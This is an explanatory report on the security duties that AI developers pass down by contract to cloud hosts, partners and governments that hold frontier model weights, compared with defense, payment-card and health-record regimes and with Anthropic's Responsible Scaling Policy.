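# Security requirements for third parties that hold frontier AI model weights

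## Who besides the developer holds frontier weights, and what is a security flow-down?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns during training and uses to turn an input into an output. The weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a usable copy can run and modify the model without its developer. Companies with closed models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, guard the weights and sell access to the models, but third parties also hold some copies. Cloud companies rent the developers the machines on which the models run, some partners run the models themselves and resell access, and some customers and governments run them on their own premises.

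An authorized holder is an organization that has a copy of the weights on machines it controls, with the developer's consent. Its guards and administrators protect that copy from theft, and they do not work for the developer. Developers therefore rely largely on contracts that require the holder to meet certain security duties and to impose the same duties on its own suppliers. A contract term of this sort is called a security flow-down. Most of the contracts are confidential, so outsiders know about the arrangements mainly from product documentation, published policies and laws.

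### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research institute RAND, explains why weights need guarding. Weights combine everything that is expensive about a model: the data, the algorithmic work and the computing power. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network) and the computing power to run it. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND put the computing cost at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). Newer models have long since overtaken the ones RAND cited, but a thief can still exploit the gap between the cost of making a model and the cost of running it.

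A thief steals weights by copying them, so the developer still has its own file and may not notice the theft. The thief can make more copies and pass them on, and the developer can't disable them because the model runs without contacting it. Once the weights are public, guarding the remaining copies no longer keeps others from getting them. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Mistral and Meta.

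A customer who uses a model through an interface sends text to someone else's servers and gets an answer back, without holding the weights. The operator of those servers can log requests, refuse some of them, ban the account, quickly tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. None of these measures works against someone who has the weights. Interfaces still leave some openings for attackers. RAND's list of 38 attack methods includes model extraction (reconstructing a model from many queries) and distillation (training an imitation on its answers), though most of the experts it consulted thought the feasibility of such AI-specific attacks very uncertain.

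Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous capabilities, usually work through an interface and don't receive the weights. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish black-box access (questions and answers only), grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internal signals) and white-box access, which includes the weights. They consulted 39 experts for the paper, which Google supported, and describe closed models as reachable only through controlled interfaces because developers restrict access for security reasons. An evaluator with white-box access doesn't necessarily hold the weights, because the developer can let it inspect them on the developer's own machines.

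### Who controls the building, the machine, the software and the key

A holder's power over the weights depends on how far it controls the building, the machine, the serving software (the programs that load the weights and answer requests) and the decryption key, which turns an encrypted file into usable weights. In the table, "inferred" marks claims based on the nature of the arrangement rather than on a published statement. The entries for licensees, on-premises customers and government operators describe the typical case, and individual deals may differ.

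| Kind of holder | Building | Machine | Serving software | Decryption key | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Host or its landlord | Host | Developer | Developer, perhaps through the host's key service (inferred) | Microsoft, for Claude "Hosted on Azure" |
| Serving partner | Partner or its landlord | Partner | Partner | Partner (inferred) | Amazon, for Claude in Bedrock |
| Licensee | Licensee or its cloud host | Licensee or its cloud host | Licensee | Licensee (inferred) | Microsoft, for OpenAI's models |
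| On-premises customer | Customer | Customer, sometimes on hardware from the vendor | Vendor's package on the customer's site | Customer or vendor, depending on the product (inferred) | Buyers of Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud |
| Government operator | Government or its contractor | Government or its contractor | Government, contractor or the developer's cleared staff | Government (inferred) | Los Alamos National Laboratory, for OpenAI models |

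Encryption protects weights stored on a disk, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them into memory to run the model, so whoever controls the machine could read them there even without the key. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by running the program in a hardware-protected area designed to be unreadable to the machine's owner.

Amazon can hold the same models as both a cloud host and a serving partner. Under Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, it is a cloud host because Anthropic runs the service on infrastructure from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, while AWS handles login and billing. In Amazon Bedrock, it is a serving partner because AWS operates the whole serving system. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns one "Model Deployment Account" for each model provider in every region where Bedrock is available. After a provider delivers a model, AWS copies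 the provider's inference and training software into these accounts, which providers cannot access. A model cannot run without its weights, so AWS presumably copies those too, and a single authorized holder may then have copies in many regions.

According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must agree to share data with the model provider before they can use certain models, including Claude Fable 5. This can help the provider spot misuse, but it gives the provider no control over the machines that hold the weights.

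AWS's SOC and ISO audit reports (independent checks of a company's security controls) cover Bedrock but not Claude Platform on AWS, because the latter is a third party's product. The exclusion applies to the service Anthropic runs, but not necessarily to the underlying data centers.

A company that sells access to a model may not hold its weights. Microsoft sells Claude through its Foundry service, and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* lists two hosting options. With "Hosted on Azure", Anthropic operates the service on Microsoft's infrastructure and runs the model itself, according to both Microsoft and Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available*. With "Hosted on Anthropic", Anthropic operates the service on its own infrastructure, so Microsoft can sell access without having a copy of the weights.

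The other examples are less detailed. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models and builds them into its own products. Google offers Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud for customers' own data centers. Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, began running OpenAI models on its Venado supercomputer in 2025. These facts don't establish who has the key or who may log in to repair the system.

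### How a flow-down works, and where it stops

A flow-down is a contract term that requires a supplier or partner to meet security duties the other party has accepted, and to pass them on to its own subcontractors. Suppose a developer has promised to let only authorized people into the rooms that hold its weights and to log every visitor. The developer rents machines from a cloud host, so it writes both duties into its contract with the host. The host leases the building from a data-center company, whose guards control the door, so it can keep its promise only if the lease requires that company to check badges and keep the log. If the lease omits these duties, the developer may never find out, because it has probably not seen the lease.

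The landlord is not an authorized holder, since it controls the building and not the machines. It still belongs in the chain because anyone with physical access to a server can tamper with it or steal a disk. But not every duty applies to every party in the chain. A landlord can act on a rule about guards but not on one about software updates, so the host has to choose which duties to pass on and how to word them. The developer depends on that choice and will often have no say in it.

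The developer normally cannot sue the landlord either. In common-law countries, the doctrine of privity generally lets only the parties to a contract enforce it. The developer has a contract with the host, and the host has a lease with the landlord, but the developer and the landlord have no contract with each other. If a guard lets a thief in, the developer's claim is against the host for failing to provide the promised security, and the host can then pursue the landlord. To get around this, the lease can give the developer a right to enforce particular terms, or the landlord can sign a separate undertaking with the developer. Both need the landlord's consent, and a landlord with many tenants has little reason to accept duties toward its tenants' customers.

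Money won through such a claim also would not recover a stolen copy of the weights. A flow-down therefore has to help prevent theft by giving each party a reason to check the next one down. This makes the clauses on audit, subcontractors and incident reports at least as important as those on damages.

Even a host under contract to the developer can be hard for the developer to assess. The Atlantic Council (2026), a US think tank, found that cloud providers do not comprehensively disclose flaws in their services that require no customer action to fix. Microsoft and Google said in 2024 that they would publish identifiers for the critical ones. The Atlantic Council also warned that newer AI-focused clouds may lack the mature security operations of the big providers, and that the scarcity of AI chips may lead buyers to put quick access ahead of security. Its conclusion that leading AI developers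 "lack the ability to demand transparency" from their infrastructure probably goes too far, because the brief documents a gap in public disclosure, and a developer that is one of a host's largest customers may well get the undisclosed information privately.

### RAND's five security levels

A duty to keep weights "secure" means little unless the parties agree on which attackers the weights must be protected from. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strongest attacker that a system at each level should withstand. It sorts attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation.

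| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Rough size of one operation | Who this includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers, hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
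| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institution, standard operation (OC4) | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top cyber-capable institution, top-priority operation (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

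Each security level assumes a much stronger attacker than the one below it. From SL3 to SL4, the attacker's budget grows tenfold and the attacker gains state resources, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year. RAND is also less confident about defenses at the highest level. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, but for SL5 it requires only that someone could plausibly claim this, and in 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable.

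RAND's security levels cover insiders, people with legitimate access to the relevant systems, only from SL3 up, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. RAND was thinking mainly of company employees, and people still dispute whether a cloud host's staff count as insiders.

RAND wrote its measures for AI developers, not their partners, although one of the five settings it considered is on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model independently. But some of the measures concern suppliers. SL2 includes a review of vendors' security, and SL3 requires supply-chain security to be "commensurate with the organization's security", which RAND applies even to air conditioners. The SL3 requirement is close to a flow-down, because on a plain reading, a developer at SL3 whose suppliers are at SL2 does not meet the SL3 benchmark. It is less clear whether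 a cloud host counts as a supplier, because RAND also treats cloud providers' data centers as a security measure at SL1.

A contract that required only "SL4" would leave the developer and the holder much to dispute, so a usable clause has to list the measures. RAND describes its own lists of measures as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. The experts it interviewed largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

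RAND has extended the scale since 2024 but has not replaced it. A revision in June 2024 changed the acknowledgments, the formatting and one appendix. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) added a parallel scale for the techniques and know-how behind AI models. It reprinted the 2024 attacker categories and renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with the W standing for weights, to distinguish the two scales. Outside RAND, more than 50 participants, including data-center operators, chip providers and AI developers, are collaborating on a technical roadmap and standard for SL5, the top level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

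## How do security flow-downs work in defense, payments and health care?

Few contracts covering model weights are public, but other industries have used security flow-downs for years under published rules. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War, shares unclassified technical information with contractors, who pass it to suppliers that have no contract with the department. Shops share card numbers with payment processors, and hospitals share patient records with billing companies. As with model weights, a thief can copy any of this information without its owner noticing.

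### What the defense clause requires

The department sets its terms in a standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The clause is part of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the department's purchasing rules. It protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified information that law or government policy requires holders to safeguard and that the department supplies or the contractor handles in its work on the contract. A typical example is a restricted engineering drawing of a weapon part. The definition probably doesn't cover the weights of a general commercial model, though it might cover a version trained on restricted military data.

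The clause requires "adequate security", which it defines as protection commensurate with the probability and consequences of loss. That definition is open to dispute, so the clause also sets a minimum. The contractor's own systems must meet NIST SP 800-171, a list of security requirements from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers areas such as access control, logging and staff training. The clause requires the version in effect when the department invites bids, but the department later fixed the requirement at Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Revision 2 contains 110 requirements. A contractor that wants to skip one, or replace it with something equally effective, must ask the department in writing.

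Contractors often keep their files with an outside cloud provider, and they must then "require and ensure" that the provider's security is equivalent to the Moderate baseline of FedRAMP, the federal government's authorization program for cloud services. The provider must also follow the clause's rules on reporting incidents and preserving evidence. The word "ensure" makes the contractor answerable for a company it doesn't control. A developer that promises to protect weights on a cloud host's machines is in much the same position.

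The contractor must report a cyber incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it. The definition of an incident includes a potentially adverse effect on a system, so the contractor can't wait for proof of theft. It must work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder may have reached, and send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center. It must also keep copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days after the report and give investigators access to equipment if they ask.

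Paragraph (m), the flow-down, requires the contractor to copy the clause into every subcontract that involves covered defense information, and into subcontracts for support that the government has designated as critical to moving or sustaining the armed forces. The contractor must copy it "without alteration, except to identify the parties". Since the copied text includes paragraph (m), each subcontractor has to impose the same terms on the next. A prime contractor (the company that contracts directly with the government) therefore can't soften the wording for a supplier. It does decide whether the information a supplier needs still counts as covered defense information, consulting the government if necessary. If it wrongly decides that the information doesn't count, the supplier never receives the clause and so can't pass it on.

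### What CMMC adds, and what the Pentagon has paused

A company can sign the clause but do little to meet it, so the Pentagon created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program to check which contractors and subcontractors have the required safeguards. Level 1 covers basic contract information. Level 2 covers controlled unclassified information, a government-wide category that includes restricted technical drawings. Level 3 adds requirements for some of that information.

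The department planned to introduce the program in phases, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Phase 1 relies mainly on self-assessments by companies at Levels 1 and 2. Phase 2 would have brought in accredited outside assessors for many Level 2 contracts, and Phase 3 would have sent the department's own assessors to companies at Level 3.

Only Phase 1, which began on November 10, 2025, is in force. Phase 2 was due a year later, but the department suspended it on July 13, 2026. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026) instructs the officers who manage the department's contracts to remove the suspended requirements from new solicitations and existing contracts. The department may still require a self-assessment at Level 1 or 2. The suspension was still in place on November 18, when small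 contractors testified before a House subcommittee, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

The suspension did not change the underlying clause. Contractors still have to meet NIST SP 800-171, report incidents within 72 hours and pass the terms on to subcontractors. They also have to affirm their compliance every year. NCMBC's *CMMC Updates* concludes that enforcement now depends more on the accuracy of contractors' signed self-assessments, although the department still conducts some assessments itself.

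Cost was the department's main reason for the pause. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reports that the department cited Small Business Administration estimates of $593,800 per certification for small businesses that need an outside assessor and about $388,600 for those that can assess themselves. If the two groups of companies are comparable, the outside assessment accounts for about a third of the higher figure, and the rest goes to meeting the standard and documenting it. Costs vary a great deal. The head of a five-person company told the House subcommittee that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessor and any fixes.

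Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, gave another reason for rethinking the program: compliance is a check at one point in time and "doesn't equal security". Matthew Travis, who heads CMMC's accreditation body, opposes the retreat to self-assessment. In *The Cyber AB's Response*, he wrote that the defense industry had already tried self-attestation and failed. His organization depends on outside assessment to exist. The two positions are compatible, because an outside assessor can catch a company that is lying about its controls and still miss a weakness that appears the following month.

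### One drawing, three companies

Suppose the Army orders an armored vehicle, and the prime contractor produces a restricted drawing of an axle. The prime hires a machine shop to make the axle, and the machine shop hires a heat-treatment company, a second-tier supplier two contracts below the prime, to harden the steel.

The prime contractor has to recognize that the drawing is covered defense information and keep it on a system that meets NIST SP 800-171. To prove this under Phase 1, it writes a system security plan, assesses itself, records the result in a government database and affirms its compliance each year. It then copies the clause, word for word, into its contract with the machine shop. The clause does not require the prime contractor to inspect the shop.

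The machine shop takes on the same duties for its own systems. If it keeps the drawing in cloud storage, it has to make sure the provider meets the equivalent of FedRAMP Moderate. It must also decide what to send to the heat-treatment company. Ideally it would send only a temperature and a hardness, but Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, told the House subcommittee that engineering drawings "can't be neatly separated or redacted" without losing critical manufacturing details. The heat-treatment company may therefore get the whole drawing, in which case the whole clause applies to it too. If it can't afford to comply, the machine shop has to find another heat-treatment supplier, and there may be few.

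Suppose the heat-treatment company complies and later finds an intruder on its network. It reports directly to the department within 72 hours, using a department-approved digital certificate. The department's system assigns the report a number. The company passes that number to the machine shop as soon as practicable, and the machine shop passes it to the prime. The clause doesn't require the heat-treatment company to show either of them the full report.

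This arrangement partly gets around the privity problem. The department has no contract with the heat-treatment company, but it learns of the break-in without waiting for two other companies to pass on the news. A model developer could similarly require a cloud host's leases and supplier contracts to include a duty to report incidents directly to the developer. The developer would still depend on the host to insert and enforce the term, whereas a defense supplier that ignores the clause also risks government action.

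### Payment cards and health records

Card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) without the government, after widespread fraud. Its requirement 12.8 applies to a company that shares card data with a service provider, such as a shop that uses an outside payment processor. The shop must vet the provider before hiring it and get a written agreement in which the provider accepts responsibility for the data it handles. The shop must check at least once a year whether the provider still complies with the standard. It must also record which of them is responsible for each requirement, so that neither assumes the other is doing the work.

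Requirement 12.9 puts matching duties on the provider, which must acknowledge its responsibility in writing and answer customers' requests for information about its compliance. The second duty would be useful for model weights, since a host under a similar rule couldn't refuse to tell a developer whether it met the agreed standard.

Under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), an outside company that handles patient records for a hospital or insurer is a "business associate." The hospital must have a contract that requires the business associate to safeguard the records, report breaches and get the same commitments from its own subcontractors. When the contract ends, the business associate must return or destroy the records where feasible. The hospital doesn't have to audit the business associate. Since 2013, the Department of Health and Human Services has been able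 to fine business associates and their subcontractors directly, so the hospital's contract is no longer the only way to enforce their duties.

| Regime | Who is bound | Who checks | Who pays for a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFARS and CMMC Phase 1 | The prime contractor and each subcontractor that handles covered defense information | Mostly the company itself, with some government assessments | The company, which may lose contracts or face a fraud claim |
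| PCI DSS | Merchants, banks, payment processors and their service providers | An accredited assessor or the company itself, depending largely on its size; customers also check their providers each year | Usually the merchant or provider, because card companies charge its bank and the bank passes on the cost by contract |
| HIPAA | Hospitals, insurers, business associates and their subcontractors | The health department, often after a complaint or breach | The organization at fault, through government fines or settlements |

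### Do the duties reach the suppliers?

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study (Mitch, Malone et al., 2025), compared security regimes in US industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found too little public data on companies' security performance to say which approach protects best. By comparing how the regimes operated, it identified four elements that each one needs: an institution with the authority and staff to run it, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Regimes with a weak element had more trouble getting companies to comply.

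The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes safeguards part of the licensing of nuclear plant operators. Enforcement depends on that kind of legal authority, as a federal program for chemical plants shows. The program set 18 security standards for high-risk plants, but Congress let its legal authority lapse in 2023, and the agency in charge can no longer enforce them. The government had also gone more than a decade without reviewing the program's cybersecurity guidance.

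Health care regulators still have the legal authority to enforce security rules but lack the staff. Mitch and colleagues report that the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and was as low as 60 at one point, while complaints and incidents rose substantially. In 2024 the health department's inspector general found that the department's audits were too narrow to assess how well organizations protected electronic records. In payments, the weak point was the security checks. Independent researchers found that some approved tools for scanning companies' systems missed known flaws, and that some companies received certification despite serious weaknesses.

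Much of the recent evidence on defense contractors comes from companies with a commercial interest. Kovacs (2026), *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reports similar findings from surveys that two vendors, Kiteworks and CyberSheath, published in August 2026. A survey by Redspin, which assesses contractors for CMMC, is more relevant to flow-downs because it asked how prime contractors responded when the government suspended its requirement for outside certification. According to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*, 23.3 percent of primes said they were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors and 39.5 percent were undecided, so roughly 37 percent had apparently kept it. MeriTalk gives no sample size, and some of the primes that kept the requirement may expect the government to reinstate it. Still, the results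 suggest that a large customer can insist on outside certification even when no rule requires it.

A contractor that bills the government while knowing it hasn't met the contract's security terms may violate the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

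In November 2026 the defense and aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace agreed to pay $13 million to settle False Claims Act allegations over contracts and subcontracts for the Army, the Missile Defense Agency and NASA. According to Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026), the government alleged that the companies had stored covered defense information with a cloud provider for 20 months without ensuring that the provider met the FedRAMP Moderate equivalent. It also alleged missing security plans and inaccurate assessments, but not a particular break-in. The cloud storage was one of five categories of alleged deficiency, and the settlement resolves the allegations without proving them. The case still shows that the government may bring a fraud claim partly because a contractor failed to check its cloud provider.

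Other companies have settled for smaller sums:

- Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes propulsion systems, paid $9 million over claims that it had misrepresented its compliance, according to the Department of Justice's *Aerojet Rocketdyne Agrees to Pay $9 Million*.
- Several defense companies together agreed to pay $8.4 million in May 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *Defense Contractors To Pay $8.4 Million To Resolve False Claims Act Allegations* (2025).
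- Aero Turbine and the private equity firm Gallant Capital Partners paid $1.75 million after disclosing violations themselves and got credit for cooperating, as the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M* records.

These cases don't show how common violations are, because they include only violations that the government, a whistleblower or the company itself exposed. But they show that companies can be penalized, sometimes years later. The claims against the ILC companies covered conduct going back to January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement. Even a payment that late may make other companies more careful.

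### What a private contract can supply

The stronger regimes name a standard, require someone other than the company to check compliance, and punish those who fall short. A developer can easily name a standard in a contract over weights by attaching NIST SP 800-171 or RAND's measures for a given security level, and can copy the defense rule that nobody further down the chain may alter the text. Choosing a strong enough standard is harder. NIST SP 800-171 protects controlled unclassified information, and a company could meet it in full without being able to stop the state-backed attackers at the top of RAND's scale. RAND's measures are better suited to protecting weights, but RAND didn't write them as a compliance standard.

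A contract can also require outside inspection, and the payment card industry already accredits its own assessors for PCI DSS. But the holder has to agree to be inspected, and a cloud host with more demand for its chips than it can meet has little reason to let each developer send its own team. A shared certification would be cheaper for everyone. Mitch and colleagues outline an industry-run scheme like this for AI developers and rate its likely security and compliance both "medium-low", compared with "high" for standards that the government enforces. These ratings are judgments, since no such scheme exists to measure.

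Private contracts are weakest on penalties. A developer can claim damages, end the contract or withhold its next model, but these threats work when the holder is the more dependent party. Card companies have that advantage over shops, because few shops can do without card payments and the major card brands all back the same standard. A developer that depends on one cloud company for most of its computing power may have much less leverage over that company. Much of the harm from a theft also falls on the developer and the public rather than on the holder.

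The electricity industry's reliability council ran a voluntary regime for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it. The council asked for legal powers, and in 2005 Congress gave it the authority to penalize them. Developers can't create that authority by contract, nor can they give a host's employees the right to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The False Claims Act could apply to a weight holder that sells AI services to the government and lies about its security, but not to one with only private customers.

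## What do developers' safety frameworks say about weights held by others?

A frontier safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states which model capabilities it would consider dangerous and how it would protect a model that has them, including against theft of the weights. These frameworks began as voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have started to require them (Anthropic, 2026).

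How much a framework protects a partner's copy depends on what the developer has promised. Suppose a developer limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold its weights, but one of its cloud hosts has no such limit. If the developer promised to meet its standard wherever its weights are kept, it has broken that promise unless the host has an equally effective safeguard. If it promised to document how it meets the standard, it must document what the host does instead. If it promised only to aim for the standard, the developer can keep serving the model while the gap is being closed.

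Anthropic has come close to each of these promises since 2025. It publishes its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with notes on what changed in each version, so outsiders can follow much of the shift.

### The clause in version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on May 14, 2025. It sorted protections into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 as the baseline. It required two ASL-3 standards, one against misuse and one against theft of the weights, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

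The ASL-3 Security Standard required strong protection against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state-sponsored programs that use untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It also excluded insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights, which could include staff at cloud hosts. ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's SL3, which covers insiders with significant access.

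Both ASL-3 standards ended with an item called "Third-party environments". Anthropic had to document how all relevant models would meet the standard's other criteria, even in the environment of a partner with "a different set of safeguards". For weight security, those criteria were a threat model (an account of who might attack and how), controls to match it, and plans for audits. The controls included physical security, encryption, limits on access to the weights, supply-chain security and monitoring. The audits were supposed to include attacks by expert testers and sample checks of whether the controls worked. On a literal reading, Anthropic had to explain how all of this would apply to a partner's machines.

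A partner could therefore use different safeguards from Anthropic's, but the result had to meet the same standard. The clause put the duty on Anthropic, not the partner, and required only a document. The document mattered because Anthropic had to compile a report arguing that it met the standard. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the argument succeeded. If it failed, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further scaling, so a serious weakness at a partner should have been enough to delay a model.

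Partners' copies would have complicated the emergency measures. If Anthropic couldn't meet the standard immediately, it could use interim measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network that did meet it. If those weren't possible either, Anthropic would delete the weights. It would presumably need Amazon's cooperation to delete the copies in Bedrock, but the passage on deletion doesn't mention partners.

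Weaker models had less protection of this kind. The ASL-2 Security Standard required regular reviews of vendors' and suppliers' security, but it had no item on partners' environments.

The ASL-3 clause probably dates from version 2.0, in October 2024, when Anthropic replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 safeguards with overall requirements. Anthropic's change notes for versions 2.1 and 2.2 do not include its addition. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) still lists the ASL-3 security measures it planned in 2024, which range from software inventories to fake model weights that would lure intruders. None of these measures specifically places a duty on partners. Anthropic did name consistency across platforms as a subject for further research, but as part of its plans for preventing misuse.

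Most of the checking under version 2.2 was internal. The Responsible Scaling Officer had to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. Anthropic also had to send the safeguards report to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes, and the public would get a summary. Anthropic had to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year.

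About once a year, an outside reviewer would assess whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had written its account of a partner's security without learning whether it was true.

### Nine controls for partners

The same month, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 under both ASL-3 standards. It hadn't established that the model needed them, but it couldn't rule that out. In Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company matched each criterion to the measures it had taken. For weight security in third-party environments, it wrote that partners "must implement equivalent security controls" and gave nine examples:

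- multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in
- code review by more than one person
- access based on a person's role
- integrity verification, which can detect tampering
- logical separation, which keeps systems apart through software
- protections against insider threats
- audit logs
- penetration testing, in which authorized testers try to break in
- approval controls on access to model deployments

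This is the nearest Anthropic came to promising that every copy would meet its standard. The word "must" suggests that the controls are contract terms, though Anthropic doesn't quote any contract. The word "equivalent" is more ambiguous, since a partner could take it to mean either the same controls or different ones that protect the weights equally well. Anthropic doesn't explain who would settle a disagreement.

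Anthropic treated attacks through hosts as a threat. The six main attack routes it identified included compromising cloud-hosted systems, and its examples of supply-chain attacks included attacks on cloud infrastructure providers.

Anthropic was much less specific about how partners' security would be verified. It described outside audits of its own ASL-3 controls, and certifications such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001 for its security program, but named no auditor in its entry on partners. Partners had to run penetration tests, but Anthropic didn't say whether it sees the results or who chooses the testers. It also acknowledged that its own controls had exceptions and bypasses that it needed to reduce, and partners' controls may well have them too.

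An outsider could disprove a promise like this by finding one partner without an equivalent control, but confirming it would take evidence from every partner. That evidence could be an audit report that names the systems holding the weights and gives the results of testing the nine controls on them. A cloud company's general security certificate might cover most of the same controls even if no one had examined those systems.

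### What changed in version 3

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the earlier policy on February 24, 2026. Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 on its own and at reasonable cost, but might not be able to implement the higher levels without help from governments and other companies. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

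The policy also introduced two kinds of publication. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic calls "ambitious, yet achievable" but does not treat as hard commitments. Risk Reports, which Anthropic plans to publish every three to six months, describe its models, its protections and the remaining risk.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, Anthropic plans to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic may change the details as long as the measures stay at least as robust. The policy's entry on these models names several safeguards against misuse, but for weight security it refers only to "a number of noteworthy security controls" and doesn't mention partners.

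Anthropic gave more of its reasoning in its *Risk Report* (February 2026), where it wrote that it had found the specific lists of required controls in earlier policies "overly rigid". It kept ASL-3 as a description of two aims: to resist persistent misuse and to protect the weights from most attackers. The report restated which attackers were out of scope but did not restate the duty to document how models meet the standard in partners' environments.

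None of this proves that Anthropic dropped the duty, and its change notes for versions 3.0 to 3.3 don't mention the clause. There is a good argument that the nine partner controls still apply, because they were part of the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic activated in May 2025 and now plans to maintain or improve. Version 3.4 links to the announcement of those protections. But Anthropic can change the details if it considers the new measures equally robust, so it could presumably replace some of the nine without breaking the policy. A partner's duties could then differ from the public list without outsiders knowing.

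Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are more demanding. For models that could help make known weapons, it recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that theft of the weights won't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The argument has to cover copies held by partners, because stealing any one copy is enough to get the weights. For models that could automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic suggests security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. But it does not commit to following these recommendations unilaterally, so SL4 is at most a goal for partners' copies.

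When a developer sets a goal, outsiders can check whether it reports progress and whether meeting the goal would make the weights safer. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that it had met its goal of launching "moonshot" research projects, which explore unconventional ways to achieve much stronger security. Launching such projects does not by itself make any partner's copy of the weights harder to steal. A more useful goal for protecting those copies would specify a security control and a date by which every holder would have it.

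### What the Risk Reports disclose about hosts

The February Risk Report includes an inventory of where Anthropic serves its models and an appendix on weight security. According to the inventory, customers could get Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure. Both models required ASL-3 protections. Anthropic also served a government version on AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds.

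In the appendix, Anthropic describes ten notable controls but doesn't present any of them as a requirement for hosts. The table compares them with the nine controls Anthropic listed for partners in May 2025. Those nine were examples, so "none named" in the table doesn't mean that partners lack the control.

| Anthropic's control, February 2026 | Closest control for partners, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave sensitive systems | None named |
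| A second employee approves access to weights | Approval controls on access to model deployments |
| Only pre-approved software runs on employee devices | None named |
| Hardware security keys for logging in | Multi-factor authentication, with no hardware key specified |
| Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights | None named |
| Weights can't be saved outside the security perimeter | None named |
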